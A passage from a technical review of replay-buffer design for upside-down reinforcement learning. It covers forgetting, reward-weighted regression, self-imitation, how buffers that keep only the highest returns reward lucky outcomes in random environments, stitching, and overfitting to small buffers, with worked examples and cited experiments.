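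This agrees with their earlier work on a robot control problem, in simulation and on real equipment. In *The importance of experience replay database composition in deep reinforcement learning*, de Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2015) found that training could fail if the samples were too poorly spread over states and actions. They stressed the value of bad experiences that were far from the best policy.

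The 2018 study also tested the effect of age by leaving some altered experiences in the buffer for longer. This made no visible difference on the magnet task. On the pendulum, old experiences hurt only when they showed random actions in states that an older policy had visited. The magnet agent's trouble with the full buffer therefore probably came from the wide spread of the data rather than its age.

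### What decides whether narrowing hurts

A narrow buffer holds data from a small region of states, but each update can change the network's output everywhere. Lan and colleagues demonstrate this with a standard ReLU network that had learned a sine curve. When they trained it to lower its output at one point from −1 to −1.5, it learned the new value, but the rest of its curve moved too. In the same way, the pendulum agent's updates on one swing direction changed its actions in states from the other.

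This does harm mainly if the agent will need the neglected region again. The pendulum agent needed that region because its preferred direction could flip. The magnet agent always had the same target, so it could give up accuracy elsewhere to gain accuracy near its usual path. By this reasoning, a best-Z buffer would do little harm to a UDRL agent that only receives commands for high returns.

The control frequency also affects which buffer works best. When the magnet agent chose actions 200 times a second instead of 50, the small first-in-first-out buffer went from the best option to the worst, and keeping all experience worked well. At the higher frequency, the small buffer's 10,000 steps cover only 12.5 episodes. Each action also has less effect, so it is harder to learn which actions are better. De Bruin and colleagues tried storing only some of the steps so that the buffer covered more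 time, but this recovered only part of the lost performance.

How much the agent explores also matters. De Bruin and colleagues tested six simulated robot tasks in which exploration stayed constant, and first-in-first-out buffers performed about as well as reservoir sampling. On every task, the best buffers held less than the full history, and on Reacher, where a two-jointed arm moves to random positions, they held less than a tenth of it. The team ran only a few trials of each, but the results suggest that discarding old data is much safer when new data remain varied.

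The learning algorithm also matters. On the pendulum, random states and actions helped DDPG but seemed to hurt DQN, which estimates a separate value for each of 15 possible actions. DDPG needs a critic that is accurate across the whole range of actions, whereas DQN only needs to rank the best action first.

A UDRL agent has no critic, so it can't fail through bad value estimates as the pendulum agent did. But it uses one network for all states and commands. The pendulum agent's loss of a swing direction is therefore more relevant to UDRL than its later collapse.

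### Newer evidence from single tasks

Researchers have since found forgetting within a single task in other agents and networks. Lan and colleagues trained DQN agents on four simple tasks with buffers of 32 to 10,000 steps. They compared six types of network unit, tuning the learning rate for each type and buffer size, and averaged the results over 10 runs. Performance dropped sharply as the buffer shrank with standard units such as ReLU, but stayed high on all four tasks with their own "elephant" units, which reduce the overlap between gradients for dissimilar inputs.

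In this comparison, agents with the same buffer capacity performed very differently depending on the network, so missing data cannot fully explain the drop in performance. Their buffers' contents would also have differed, because a better policy collects different experience. But the result supports the idea that much of the harm from a small buffer comes from updates on some inputs changing the network's outputs on others.

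Language-model agents also forget within a single training run. In *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a coding agent's average reward on tasks it had stopped training on fell from about 0.95 to 0.85 within 150 training steps, partly because more of its output was malformed.

*Forgetting is Everywhere* measures forgetting without dividing training into old and new tasks. The method copies a learner and trains the copies for up to 40 updates on data generated from the learner's own predictions. These data contain no new information, so any difference between the copies' average prediction and the original prediction counts as forgetting. Neural networks forgot by this measure even when the distribution of their training data never changed. For a DQN agent on CartPole, forgetting was low at first, rose while the agent was learning most, and then fell.

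In simple regression tasks, networks learned most efficiently with a moderate amount of forgetting. An agent that preserved every old response might therefore be slow to learn from the better episodes it finds.

This measure does not separate lost data from lost behaviour, because it treats stored experience as part of the learner if training will sample it later. It also combines changes across all of a learner's predictions into one number, whereas the command sweep can show which commands an agent no longer obeys.

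## When keeping the highest returns helps and when it rewards luck

A buffer of the best episodes is attractive for a user who only commands high returns, because that user loses little when the agent forgets how to get low ones. The buffer makes training favour high returns, which the supervised loss alone does not do, and it needs no value function. Researchers have also proved that reward-weighted regression, the older method that UDRL matches when there is only one command, can reach the best possible policy by favouring high returns.

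### Reward-weighted regression

Reward-weighted regression repeats two steps. The agent first collects episodes with its current policy. It then learns to imitate its own actions, giving each one a weight equal to the return that followed it. With unlimited data and a learner that can represent any policy, the result is

π_new(a | s) = Q(s, a) × π_old(a | s) / V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the old policy, and V(s) is the average of Q over the old policy's actions. If an action's expected return is twice the average, its probability doubles.

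Suppose a task lasts one step and offers two actions. The safe action always earns 5 points. The gamble earns 10 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing, so it averages 1 point. An agent that chooses between them with equal probability averages 3 points. The first update multiplies the probability of the safe action by 5/3 and that of the gamble by 1/3, which gives 83% and 17%. After three updates, the agent chooses the safe action 99% of the time and averages 4.97 points.

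A reward-weighted regression update never lowers the expected return. If the agent uses the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards, its expected return from state s rises from V(s) to V(s) + Var(Q)/V(s), where Var(Q) is the variance of the action value Q over the old policy's actions. The gain is zero only if all those actions are equally good. Researchers had long known that the method improves steadily, but had not known whether it converges to the optimum until Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) proved that it does in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*. With finitely many states and actions, the remaining error shrinks at least as fast as a geometric sequence.

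The proof requires positive rewards, a starting policy that gives every action some chance, and a learner that can represent any policy exactly. Adding a constant to every reward can make them all positive, but it slows learning. Adding 100 points to each return raises the averages of the two actions in the example to 105 and 101. Each round then multiplies the odds of the safe action by 1.04 instead of 5, so the agent needs about 125 rounds to get as far as it did in three.

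For replay buffers, the most important condition is that all the data in each round come from the current policy. Štrupl and colleagues leave the reuse of older episodes to future work.

### Tasks with only two possible returns

Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues argue that a buffer that favours high returns can turn UDRL into reward-weighted regression. They assume that every episode returns either 0 or 1, and that the agent trains only on segments that run to the end of an episode. The argument then goes as follows:

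1. The buffer gradually fills with episodes that returned 1.
2. The program derives its commands from those episodes, so it always commands a return of 1.
3. Every episode that enters the buffer from then on was aiming for 1 and reached it.
4. With a single command there is nothing to average over, so the update just multiplies the old policy by Q.

When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, keeping only the successful episodes is harmless because it gives each episode the same weight that reward-weighted regression would. Any single success may be lucky, but an action that succeeds twice as often will appear in twice as many of the kept episodes for the same number of attempts.

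This argument is informal and does not cover ties between stored episodes. Suppose one arm of a bandit wins 50% of the time and another wins 60%. An agent that tries both equally often collects five wins from the first arm for every six from the second, so training on those wins makes it choose the better arm 55% of the time. If fresh wins replace the whole buffer in each round, the odds of choosing the better arm grow by a factor of 1.2 per round, and the agent chooses it 86% of the time after ten rounds. But if ties favor stored wins over new ones, the buffer never changes once it is full, and the agent stays at 55%.

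In *Learning Self-Imitating Diverse Policies*, Gangwani, Liu and Peng (2018) use a bandit of this kind to illustrate a weakness of their method. The method imitates the highest-return episodes so far, so wins from both arms end up in the buffer and the agent has trouble telling which arm is better.

### Self-imitation learning

Imitating one's own best episodes has helped most in tasks where rewards are rare. Oh, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Imitation Learning*, added this to A2C, an agent that learns a policy and a value estimate from its newest experience. In their Atari experiments, the agent also had a buffer of 100,000 past steps and made four extra updates from it for every ordinary one. For a stored step with state s, action a and remaining return R, the extra policy loss is

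−log π(a | s) × max(R − V(s), 0)

The agent imitates a past action only if the return is higher than its current estimate, and it imitates the action more strongly when the gap is larger. Steps with larger gaps are also sampled more often.

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must pick up a key before opening a door. Plain A2C often found the key by chance but did not learn to fetch it reliably. With self-imitation, the agent quickly learned to fetch the key, explored from there and learned to open the door. Over 49 Atari games, self-imitation raised the median score from 96% of human level to 139% and improved the agent's score on 35 games. On six of seven games where rewards are especially hard to find, the agent also beat agents that earn a bonus for exploring.

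Some results were worse with self-imitation. On Star Gunner the agent scored about 31,000, compared with 57,000 for plain A2C. Oh and colleagues observed that on a few games the agent learned quickly at first and then got stuck, and that they could fix this by reducing self-imitation. In a small grid world with a distant treasure and two apples near the start, the agent settled for the apples unless it also received an exploration bonus. On Venture the agent never found a reward, so it had nothing to imitate.

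The theoretical justification for keeping the highest returns depends on the environment being deterministic. If an agent once collected 10 points from a state, it can do so again by repeating its actions, so the best achievable return from that state must be at least 10. In a random environment, the same actions may earn less the next time, so a single return of 10 doesn't show that the agent can expect 10 again.

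In the safe-or-gamble task, when the agent's value estimate is 3, the self-imitation loss gives each stored safe action a weight of 2. A stored gamble gets a weight of 7 if it won and 0 if it lost, which averages 0.7, so self-imitation favours the safe action. By the time the agent almost always plays safe, its estimate is close to 5. At 4.8, a safe action has a weight of only 0.2 while a gamble averages 0.52, so self-imitation pushes the agent back towards gambling. Oh and colleagues' agent is partly protected because it also learns from losing gambles through its ordinary A2C updates. A UDRL agent has no such second learning rule.

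Later researchers extended self-imitation. *Self-Imitation Learning from Demonstrations* (2022) adds outside demonstrations to the agent's own experience. Gangwani and colleagues train networks to distinguish the agent's current behaviour from its best past episodes, and reward the agent at every step for resembling those episodes. This worked much better than existing methods when rewards were sparse or came only at the end of an episode. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) applies self-imitation to language-model agents, where it tends to reduce the variety of the agent's choices too early. To counter this, the paper proposes a schedule that balances self-imitation against a reward for exploration.

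### How a best-Z buffer fills with lucky gambles

Suppose a UDRL agent tries the safe action 50 times and the gamble 50 times, and keeps only the five episodes with the highest returns. The 50 gambles produce five wins on average, and each win beats every safe episode, so the buffer is expected to hold only winning gambles. An agent that trains on it learns to gamble every time, which earns 1 point on average, compared with 3 for choosing at random.

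There is a 57% chance of at least five wins. With fewer, some safe episodes stay in the buffer until further wins push them out.

New episodes then appear to confirm the choice. In the next 100, the agent wins about 10 times and loses about 90, but no loss can enter the buffer. Every stored gamble earned 10 points, so the program commands 10 points again. Even if random exploration leads the agent to try the safe action, its 5 points are too few to enter the buffer, so the training data can't reveal the mistake.

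A larger buffer only delays the problem. A buffer that keeps the best 50 episodes would at first hold five winning gambles and 45 safe episodes. If the agent kept gambling some of the time, wins would fill the buffer after about 500 gambles.

Like the best-5 buffer, reward-weighted regression ignores gambles that score nothing, because it gives episodes with zero return zero weight. But it still counts the safe episodes. In the first 100 episodes, 50 safe actions at 5 points each have a total weight of 250, while five wins at 10 points each have a total weight of 50. The best-5 buffer goes wrong by discarding the safe episodes, which have lower individual returns than the wins but are far more numerous.

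Štrupl and colleagues also warn that transforming rewards in reward-weighted regression can change which policy is best. Researchers have often made rewards positive by applying an exponential or another increasing function, and a well-known 2007 paper stated that such functions would leave the best policy unchanged. The counterexample is a bandit in which one arm always gives 1 point and the other gives 2 points a third of the time and otherwise nothing. The first arm is better, with an average of 1 compared with 2/3. Replacing each reward r with 3^r changes the averages to 3 for the first arm and 11/3 for the second, so the agent learns to prefer the worse arm.

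A best-Z buffer resembles an extreme version of this change, because it gives returns above the cutoff a weight of 1 and returns below it a weight of 0. With a cutoff between 5 and 10 points, the safe action has an average weight of 0 and the gamble has an average weight of 0.1, so reward-weighted regression on those weights would also converge on the gamble. In a task with only two returns, a cutoff between them doesn't change the ranking of the actions.

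### When favouring high returns hurts

Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues describe three features of an environment that together can make prioritising by return harmful:

- High returns are unlikely even under the best actions for reaching them.
- Moderate returns are easy to reach.
- Attempts at a high return can end in a very low one.

In such an environment, keeping the highest returns in the buffer can stop the agent from exploring behavior that earns moderate returns but does better on average. The safe-or-gamble task meets all three conditions. The conditions are an illustration without an experiment behind them, so it is unclear how often real tasks meet them or how strongly each must hold.

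Their conditions concern the choice of commands as well as the contents of the buffer. An agent with an unbounded buffer keeps all 50 safe episodes and all 45 lost gambles, but it still gambles every time the program commands 10 points, because every stored 10-point episode was a gamble. It would play safe if commanded to score 5. The best-5 buffer removes that option, since it holds no episode that returned 5.

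### Obeying a command and earning a high return

UDRL can also fail in random environments even when replay doesn't favour high returns. In a 2022 analysis without prioritised replay, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues gave a counterexample where averaging over commands keeps the agent from reaching the best policy. In a simulation of the version where the right action works 60% of the time, with 10,000 episodes per round, the agent's probability of choosing an action stayed more than 0.3 from the optimal value.

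This failure differs from the one in the safe-or-gamble task. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues call a policy optimal if it gives each command the highest possible chance of success. By that standard, an agent told to "get 10 points" should always gamble, because gambling succeeds 10% of the time and the safe choice never does. The gambling agent is following its command optimally, and its average score is low because it can satisfy that command only by luck.

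A buffer that favours high returns can reduce the averaging by narrowing the range of commands, but it can also select commands that only luck can satisfy. The problem of luck disappears when the only returns are 0 and 1, because the average return then equals the chance of getting 1.

### Environments that are almost deterministic

In a deterministic environment, the agent can reproduce any stored outcome. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues prove that UDRL then converges to an optimal policy. They also show that slight randomness in the environment does little harm after any fixed number of rounds, but they prove this for the limit of endless rounds only in two special cases. One requires a unique optimal policy in the deterministic environment, and the other places a condition on the starting states and commands. They also prove a general result for a version of UDRL that mixes a little uniform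 randomness into every new policy.

These results help explain why UDRL works on many standard tasks. Paster, McIlraith and Ba point out in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) that most benchmarks for such methods, including simulated robots and Atari games, are deterministic or nearly so. Success on them is weak evidence that an agent can cope with chance.

The guarantee also assumes a fixed distribution of commands, unlimited data and no replay buffer. A best-Z buffer could undermine it, because it keeps the highest-return episodes from the agent's whole history, however rare they are. Suppose the gamble yields 10 points only once in 1,000 attempts. The environment is then almost deterministic, since the gamble nearly always yields nothing. Yet a best-5 buffer would fill with winning gambles after about 5,000 attempts. The environment may therefore need to be closer to deterministic the longer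 the agent trains and the fewer episodes it keeps.

### Conditioning on average returns

Schmidhuber originally proposed the basic UDRL loop only for deterministic environments. For random ones, he suggested commands based on expected returns instead of the returns that episodes happened to produce.

Paster and colleagues developed this idea for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. They prove that an ideal learner can reliably achieve a commanded outcome only if selecting episodes by that outcome leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. The gamble fails this test because it wins 10% of the time in the full data but 100% of the time among episodes that returned 10.

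Their method, ESPER, has three phases:

1. A neural network sorts episodes into clusters. One part of the loss rewards clusters that help to predict the agent's actions. Another penalises clusters that help to predict how the environment responded, so a cluster should reflect what the agent did and not whether it was lucky.
2. A second network estimates the average return of each cluster.
3. The policy trains on these averages in place of the actual returns.

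In the safe-or-gamble task, a good clustering would put all 50 gambles in one cluster, with an average return of 1 point, and all 50 safe episodes in another, with an average of 5. The highest available command would then be 5 points, and the agent would play safe.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on three tasks with random elements. One was a gambling task in which the best action always pays 1 point. The Decision Transformer, which conditions on actual returns, averaged −0.02 even with its best target return, while ESPER averaged 1. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the Decision Transformer won 57% of games, ESPER won 81%, and Conservative Q-learning, a value-learning method, won 70%. Increasing the dataset twentyfold, to 5 million steps, did not help the Decision Transformer. But ESPER needs a decent model of the environment, and its results can vary with how the clustering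 turns out.

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) raises two further objections to ESPER. The method accounts for luck in the transitions between states but not in the rewards. It can also merge two very different behaviours if their average returns are equal, and the agent then learns a blend of both.

One alternative to conditioning the policy on the return is to condition it on a learned code z that summarises the rest of the episode. Training penalises any information in z about the next reward or state that the agent could not have predicted from the past and its own action. The code can therefore record a decision to gamble but not whether the gamble won. Before acting, the program samples many codes, estimates the expected return for each and gives the policy the code with the highest estimate. In tests on highly random environments, this method did significantly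 better than the Decision Transformer.

Other variants of the Decision Transformer bring back a learned value estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (2023) cites one that conditions on an action's advantage, which is how much better that action is than the average action, and another that uses guidance from a critic.

### Why these repairs depend on the discarded episodes

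All of these methods estimate averages from stored data, and none of them restores the data that the retention rule has removed. Every gamble in the best-5 buffer wins, so the outcome of gambling would look perfectly predictable. ESPER would therefore have no luck to remove and would compute an average return of 10. Yang and colleagues' penalty would also have nothing to penalise, and their value estimate for gambling would be 10 too. A critic trained only on this buffer would make the same mistake.

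Milder filtering can also mislead. If the buffer keeps the best 60 of the first 100 episodes, it holds all 50 safe episodes, the five winning gambles and five of the 45 losing ones. The ten stored gambles average 5 points, the same as the safe action.

| Learning rule | All 100 episodes | Best 60 | Best 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command the highest stored return | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |
| Command the highest average return | Safe | Tie | Gamble |
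| One round of weighting by return | Safe, 83% | Safe, 83% | Gamble |

Weighting episodes by return gives the same result whether the buffer keeps all 100 episodes or only the best 60, because the other 40 returned zero and would have had no weight. It still fails when the buffer keeps only the best five, which include none of the safe episodes.

Gangwani and colleagues instead propose training several self-imitating agents at once and pushing them to behave differently. This makes it more likely that at least one of them finds the best policy. But each agent still learns from its own highest returns, so a user would have to compare the agents' average returns over many new episodes, including the losses, to identify the best one.

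An unbounded buffer or reservoir sampling would supply the unlucky episodes that these repairs require. A program that must discard episodes could instead record, before discarding any, how often the agent tried each kind of behaviour and its average return. In the safe-or-gamble task, this requires only two counts and two averages. In a task with many steps, the program would first have to decide which episodes count as the same behaviour, which is the problem ESPER's clustering tries to solve.

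## Acting on commands that the buffer barely covers

Even in an environment without luck, an agent often has to act on a command that few or no stored episodes match. It can still respond sensibly if the network generalises from the episodes it has. For a command-conditioned policy, generalisation takes three forms:

- Interpolation is acting on a command that lies between stored returns. The buffer holds landings worth 200 and 220 points, say, and the command is for 210.
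- Extrapolation is acting on a command above the best stored return, such as 300 points from the same buffer.
- Stitching is combining parts of different episodes. If one episode began well and ended badly, and another did the reverse, the agent could join the two good halves.

UDRL needs interpolation. The program draws each desired return from a continuous range and then subtracts every reward from it, so the agent almost never acts on a command that exactly matches a stored one.

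It needs the other two less than one might expect. An agent can raise its average return by reproducing its good episodes more reliably. To beat its best return, it must find a new sequence of actions, which random variation in its actions can supply. The tuned Swimmer agent started each exploratory episode with a command equal to its best return so far, and it still learned to swim well. Even an agent that selects several top episodes may never receive a command above its best return, as in the earlier example where the best return was 220 and the commands stopped at about 216. Commands exceed the best return only when the selected group has a long lower tail, as with returns of 150, 210, 210 and 210, which give commands of up to about 221.

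### A guarantee that weakens with rarity

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove a limit on how far such a policy can fall short of its command. They assume a fixed dataset of unlimited size, a learner that can represent any policy, and rewards between 0 and 1. The command must also shrink by each reward received, as it does in UDRL. The bound is

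E_(s_1)[f(s_1)] − J(π_f^RCSL) ≤ ε (1/α_f + 2) H²

The left side is the shortfall: the commanded return f(s_1), averaged over starting states, minus the return J that the policy achieves on average. On the right are three quantities:

- α_f is the probability of the commanded return in the data. From every starting state, the policy that collected the data must achieve that return with at least this probability.
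- ε is the departure from determinism. In any state, after any action, the reward or next state differs from its usual value with at most this probability.
- H is the horizon, the number of steps in an episode.

Suppose an episode has 20 steps and one step in 10,000 goes differently from usual, so εH² = 0.04. If half of the data achieve the commanded return, the shortfall is at most 0.04 × (2 + 2) = 0.16 points. If only 1% do, the limit is 0.04 × (100 + 2) = 4.08 points, about a fifth of the highest possible return of 20. Below about 0.2%, the limit exceeds that highest return, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

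Filling a best-Z buffer with a rare return cannot improve this guarantee, because α_f refers to everything the policy did, not just its best results. In the safe-or-gamble task, if the points are divided by 10, so that a win earns 1, and the agent tries each action half the time, then ε is 0.1 and α_f is 0.05. The limit is then 2.2, which is too high to be informative. Because every episode in the best-5 buffer is a win, computing α_f from the buffer would give 1 and lower the limit to 0.3. That limit would be wrong, since the agent that always gambles averages 0.1 and falls short by 0.9.

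If the environment is fully deterministic, ε is zero and so is the shortfall, however rare the return. This agrees with the earlier result that an ideal learner ignores an outcome's share of the data as long as the share is above zero. With limited data, rarity matters again. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' second bound compares the trained policy π̂ with the ideal one:

J(π_f^RCSL) − J(π̂_f) ≤ (C_f/α_f) H² √(2L(π̂))

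L is the trained policy's average prediction error, and C_f measures how much more often the ideal policy visits any state than it appears in the data. Here α_f must hold in every state. If α_f falls to a tenth of its value, L must fall to a hundredth of its value to preserve the same guarantee.

### When good routes look bad in the data

Rare returns can mislead a learner even in a deterministic environment. In another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, the first action leads to one of two branches. On the better branch, each rewarded action earns 1 point, but the data-collecting policy chooses it only 10% of the time. On the worse branch, each rewarded action earns half a point, and the policy chooses it half the time. Earning 3 points therefore takes three rewarded actions on the better branch (0.1³ = 0.1%) or six on the worse branch (0.5⁶ = 1.6%). When commanded to earn 3 points,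 the agent takes the worse branch about 94% of the time.

Only a return above H/2 shows which branch is better, because the worse branch cannot produce one. Seeing such a return takes on the order of 10^(H/2) episodes, or ten billion for a horizon of 20. A UDRL agent would collect new data along the way, which might shorten the search. But a best-Z buffer could lengthen it, because the first episodes with fairly high returns would nearly all come from the worse branch and would push out the short, promising runs on the better one.

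Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the effect of rare returns with a point that moves around a plane. They recorded 100 random walks of 400 steps each, drifting towards the top right, with a goal region in the centre, and scored the same walks in three ways. When the reward rose gradually towards the goal, the supervised methods did well, though a value-learning method called IQL did better. When only the goal gave a reward, the supervised methods did poorly. In the hardest version, the agent lost 1 point for each step in a ring around the goal. Almost any walk that reached the goal spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so few or no episodes had a positive total, and the supervised agents never learned to earn one.

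Since the recorded movements were identical, the difference came from the returns attached to them. A best-Z buffer would make the hardest version worse. Walks that never approached the goal scored 0 and most walks that crossed the ring scored below 0, so the buffer would discard the episodes that show where the goal is.

### Commands above the best stored return

In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) compared two supervised agents, the Decision Transformer and RvS, on a simulated two-legged walker. RvS uses a plain feed-forward network that takes the current state and the desired average reward per remaining step. They trained both agents on three fixed datasets and then commanded returns higher than the best in each.

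On the dataset made up mostly of low returns, RvS's performance peaked near the best stored return and then dropped sharply as the commanded return rose. It did not drop this way on the two better datasets. The Decision Transformer avoided the drop on all three, but its return stayed roughly level instead of rising with the command.

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the Decision Transformer could ignore an implausible command because it receives states and desired returns as separate items and can give either one little attention. To test this, they merged each state and desired return into a single item. Over 10 runs, the altered model followed the command much more closely within the range of the data but deteriorated quickly beyond it.

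They also trained RvS to treat excessive commands like merely high ones. They took episodes from the top 5% of the dataset, raised their returns by random amounts to at least the dataset's maximum, and trained the network to choose the same actions as before. Together with a sampling rule that favours high returns, this improved RvS by 18% and the Decision Transformer by 8% on a standard set of locomotion tasks.

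These results are mixed for a best-Z buffer. Like the datasets on which RvS was reliable, the buffer concentrates on high returns. But Nguyen and colleagues decided against simply deleting low-return episodes, because this would discard most of the data. A narrow buffer also offers little evidence of how actions should change with the command. If every stored return lies between 240 and 260, a network has almost no data from which to learn what a return of 300 would require.

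A command can become excessive during an episode because subtracting a negative reward raises the desired return. If a lander is told to get 250 points and loses 30 on the way down, its desired return rises to 280. Srivastava and colleagues saw this on LunarLander and capped the desired return during evaluation at an estimate of the highest return possible.

### Joining parts of different episodes

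A buffer that ranks whole episodes by total score can discard the segments needed for stitching. Suppose a task has two stages, each worth up to 100 points, and every episode passes through the same state between them. One episode scores 100 and then 0, another scores 0 and then 100, and several score 60 and 60. A small best-Z buffer would keep the episodes that total 120 and drop the two whose better stages could be combined to score 200.

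Having both a state and a goal in the buffer is not enough for an ordinary supervised learner to get from one to the other if they never appear in the same episode. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) calls reaching a goal in this situation stitching. In the paper's smallest example, one policy always travels from state 2 through state 3 to state 5, and another from state 1 through state 3 to state 4. No episode goes from 2 to 4, so hindsight labelling never produces an example of that route, even with unlimited data. A value-learning agent can find it because its value estimates spread backwards from 4 to 3 and then from 3 to 2.

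Ghugare and colleagues noticed that a popular set of maze datasets, designed to test stitching, already contained most of the test journeys. They collected new data in which each policy stayed in its own region of the maze and the regions overlapped only slightly. RvS and the Decision Transformer both struggled with journeys between regions. Increasing the Decision Transformer's data tenfold, to 10 million steps, barely helped, and neither did adding layers.

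The same group tested stitching with returns. An agent had to collect two keys, each worth 1 point, and go back to where it started. One data-collecting policy always fetched the first key and the other always fetched the second, so no episode scored above 1. The test command was for a score of 2, which required both extrapolation and stitching.

Their remedy changes the goals in the training examples. The program first groups similar states. It then takes an example whose goal lies in one group, finds another episode that passes through that group, and replaces the goal with a later state from that episode. The example's first action is usually still a good start towards the new goal. Across ten tasks, including the two keys, this improved success by a factor of up to 2.5. The method needs a reasonable measure of how close states are to each other, which is hard to find for images.

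Supervised agents sometimes appear to stitch. In one five-state task, 3 of 10 Decision Transformers completed an unseen journey. Ghugare and colleagues found that those three had learned to ignore the goal in the starting state, where the usual action happened to be right. The other seven had learned to ignore the state. When they changed the data so that ignoring the goal no longer worked, all ten Decision Transformers failed.

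Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that the mix of episodes had a similar effect. In their easier test, some episodes led upwards from the start and others led from further along to the goal. RvS followed the first kind until it reached states where it could switch to the second, and it did almost as well as the value-learning methods. The Decision Transformer failed because it also takes the history as input, and every stored episode with that history continued upwards. When the researchers added episodes that turned right from the start, these led RvS off course and it failed too.

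Deleting the distracting episodes would help, but a best-Z buffer could not separate them from the useful ones. Only reaching the goal gives a reward, so the episodes that led upwards and those that turned right all scored zero. The buffer would drop both kinds and leave the agent with no example of how to begin.

### Newer stitching experiments

Later work shows that stitching depends on which states the data cover. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, studied value-function agents that moved boxes around a grid. In one test, the agents practised moving boxes between adjacent quarters of the grid and then had to move them to the diagonal quarter. DQN did this almost perfectly with one box but never succeeded with four. With several boxes, it could move one ahead of the others and reach an arrangement that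 was not in its training data.

In another test, the agents practised with one of three boxes already in place, then had to place all three. Solutions could stay within familiar arrangements, and most of the agents did well, including agents that learned only from complete outcomes and had no explicit mechanism for stitching. Larger value networks narrowed the gap between practice and test performance. Ghugare and colleagues got a different result when they added layers, but they used different tasks and kinds of network.

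Trajectories that only partly finish a task often have middling returns. A buffer that drops them may remove the intermediate states that a stitched solution has to pass through, which could turn an easy case like the second test into a hard one like the first.

In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) report the largest gains for a supervised policy. They train a model to generate states the agent could reach from its current state and action, including those it could reach only by switching between episodes. They then draw half of the policy's training goals from this model. The table gives average success over three runs on tasks that require stitching.

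| Tasks | Ordinary hindsight goals | With generated goals |
|---|---|---|
| Point mazes | 31% | 79% |
| Ant mazes seen as images | 29% | 56% |
| Moving cubes and pressing buttons | 13% | 52% |

In the point mazes, training episodes crossed at most four cells, while the tests could span the whole maze. Ghugare and colleagues' substitution method scored 50% on these tests. A model trained only on what followed within single episodes scored 37%, so the gain came from crossing between episodes rather than from extra synthetic data.

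The policy in this method is still supervised, but the model that supplies its goals learns partly from its own predictions for later states, much as Q-learning does. Lawson and colleagues have thus moved the value-learning step into that model. On the image tasks, HIQL, a value-learning method, still did better, at 69%.

Other methods change the command but not the data. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) proposes commanding, at each step, the best return that the data contain from the current state. In the two-stage task, an agent entering the second stage could then aim for 100 points regardless of what happened in the first. This works only if the buffer still contains an episode that scored 100 from that point.

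### How the command enters the network

The network's design determines how strongly it responds to any command, covered or not. Suppose the program simply places the state s and the command c side by side. The first layer then computes

W s + U c + b

where W, U and b are learned. The command adds the same amount to each unit whatever the state is, and later layers must work out how the two interact. This is the design that gave Srivastava and colleagues such uneven results.

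They replaced it with two designs that combine the command and the state by multiplication. In a gated layer, the command produces a number for each unit that scales the unit's response to the state. In a bilinear layer, the command produces the weights that the network applies to the state. They used these designs only in the first layer of their fully connected networks and the last layer of their convolutional networks, which process images. Arulkumaran and colleagues also used a gate for the command in their CartPole agent.

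This advice is in tension with Nguyen and colleagues' findings. A network that cannot easily ignore its command follows it more closely within the range of the data, but may also respond badly to a command outside that range. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a plain network can easily learn to ignore the command, while Nguyen and colleagues argue that RvS, which uses a plain network, cannot. The second claim is too strong, since any network can set the weights on an input to zero. Whether it does so depends on how much the command helps to predict the recorded actions.

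The buffer also affects how much the network uses the command. When returns vary widely, the command helps predict which action came next. When a best-Z buffer has narrowed to near-identical returns, the command adds very little to that prediction, so training does little to keep the network using it. A multiplying layer offers some protection, but the agent that scored over 200 points for most commands on the sparse version of LunarLander shows that how closely an agent follows commands can still vary with the random seed.

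### Overfitting to a small buffer

Besides training too little on an outcome, an agent can train too much on too few episodes, particularly when the buffer is small and the replay ratio is high. If Srivastava and colleagues' LunarLander agent stored 50 episodes instead of 600 and made the same number of updates, it would draw each stored step about 384 times over 50 rounds, instead of 32.

With that much repetition, a network can start to memorise the recorded actions. Suppose the right policy in some region chooses one action 75% of the time and another 25%. In a task with continuous states, the buffer contains each exact state only once, with a single recorded action. A network that gives that action nearly 100% probability has a lower training loss than one that learned the true proportions. The network that memorised will then tend to repeat old episodes when it generates new ones, which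 makes the buffer even less varied.

The command can make memorising easier. If 50 stored episodes all have different returns, a desired return of 217.4 identifies one of them, and the network can learn it as a label for that episode's actions. A command halfway between two such labels may then produce a mixture of actions from two unrelated episodes. This overfitting would damage interpolation, the one kind of generalisation that UDRL always needs.

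Recent evidence on heavy replay is mixed and comes mainly from value-learning agents. Kang and colleagues' humanoid agent had large value errors despite resets, but uniform replay still worked well at high volume in Korniak and colleagues' sweeps. Those sweeps used a buffer of a million steps, so they do not test heavy replay from a small buffer.

One older result suggests that supervised agents can tolerate some repeated sampling of the same data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained RvS on 25 human demonstrations of a simulated hand turning a pen, making 128 million draws, or more than five million per demonstration. RvS still performed about as well as IQL, and the Decision Transformer did better than both. But skilled demonstrations are worth memorising, whereas much of a UDRL agent's buffer consists of actions chosen partly at random.

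Brandfonbrener and colleagues also set aside a tenth of their episodes for validation, and a UDRL agent could do the same with its buffer. If the loss keeps falling on the training episodes but rises on comparable held-out ones, the agent is overfitting. An agent that has forgotten an outcome would instead predict badly on old episodes that it once predicted well.

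## Methods for keeping old and rare outcomes in training

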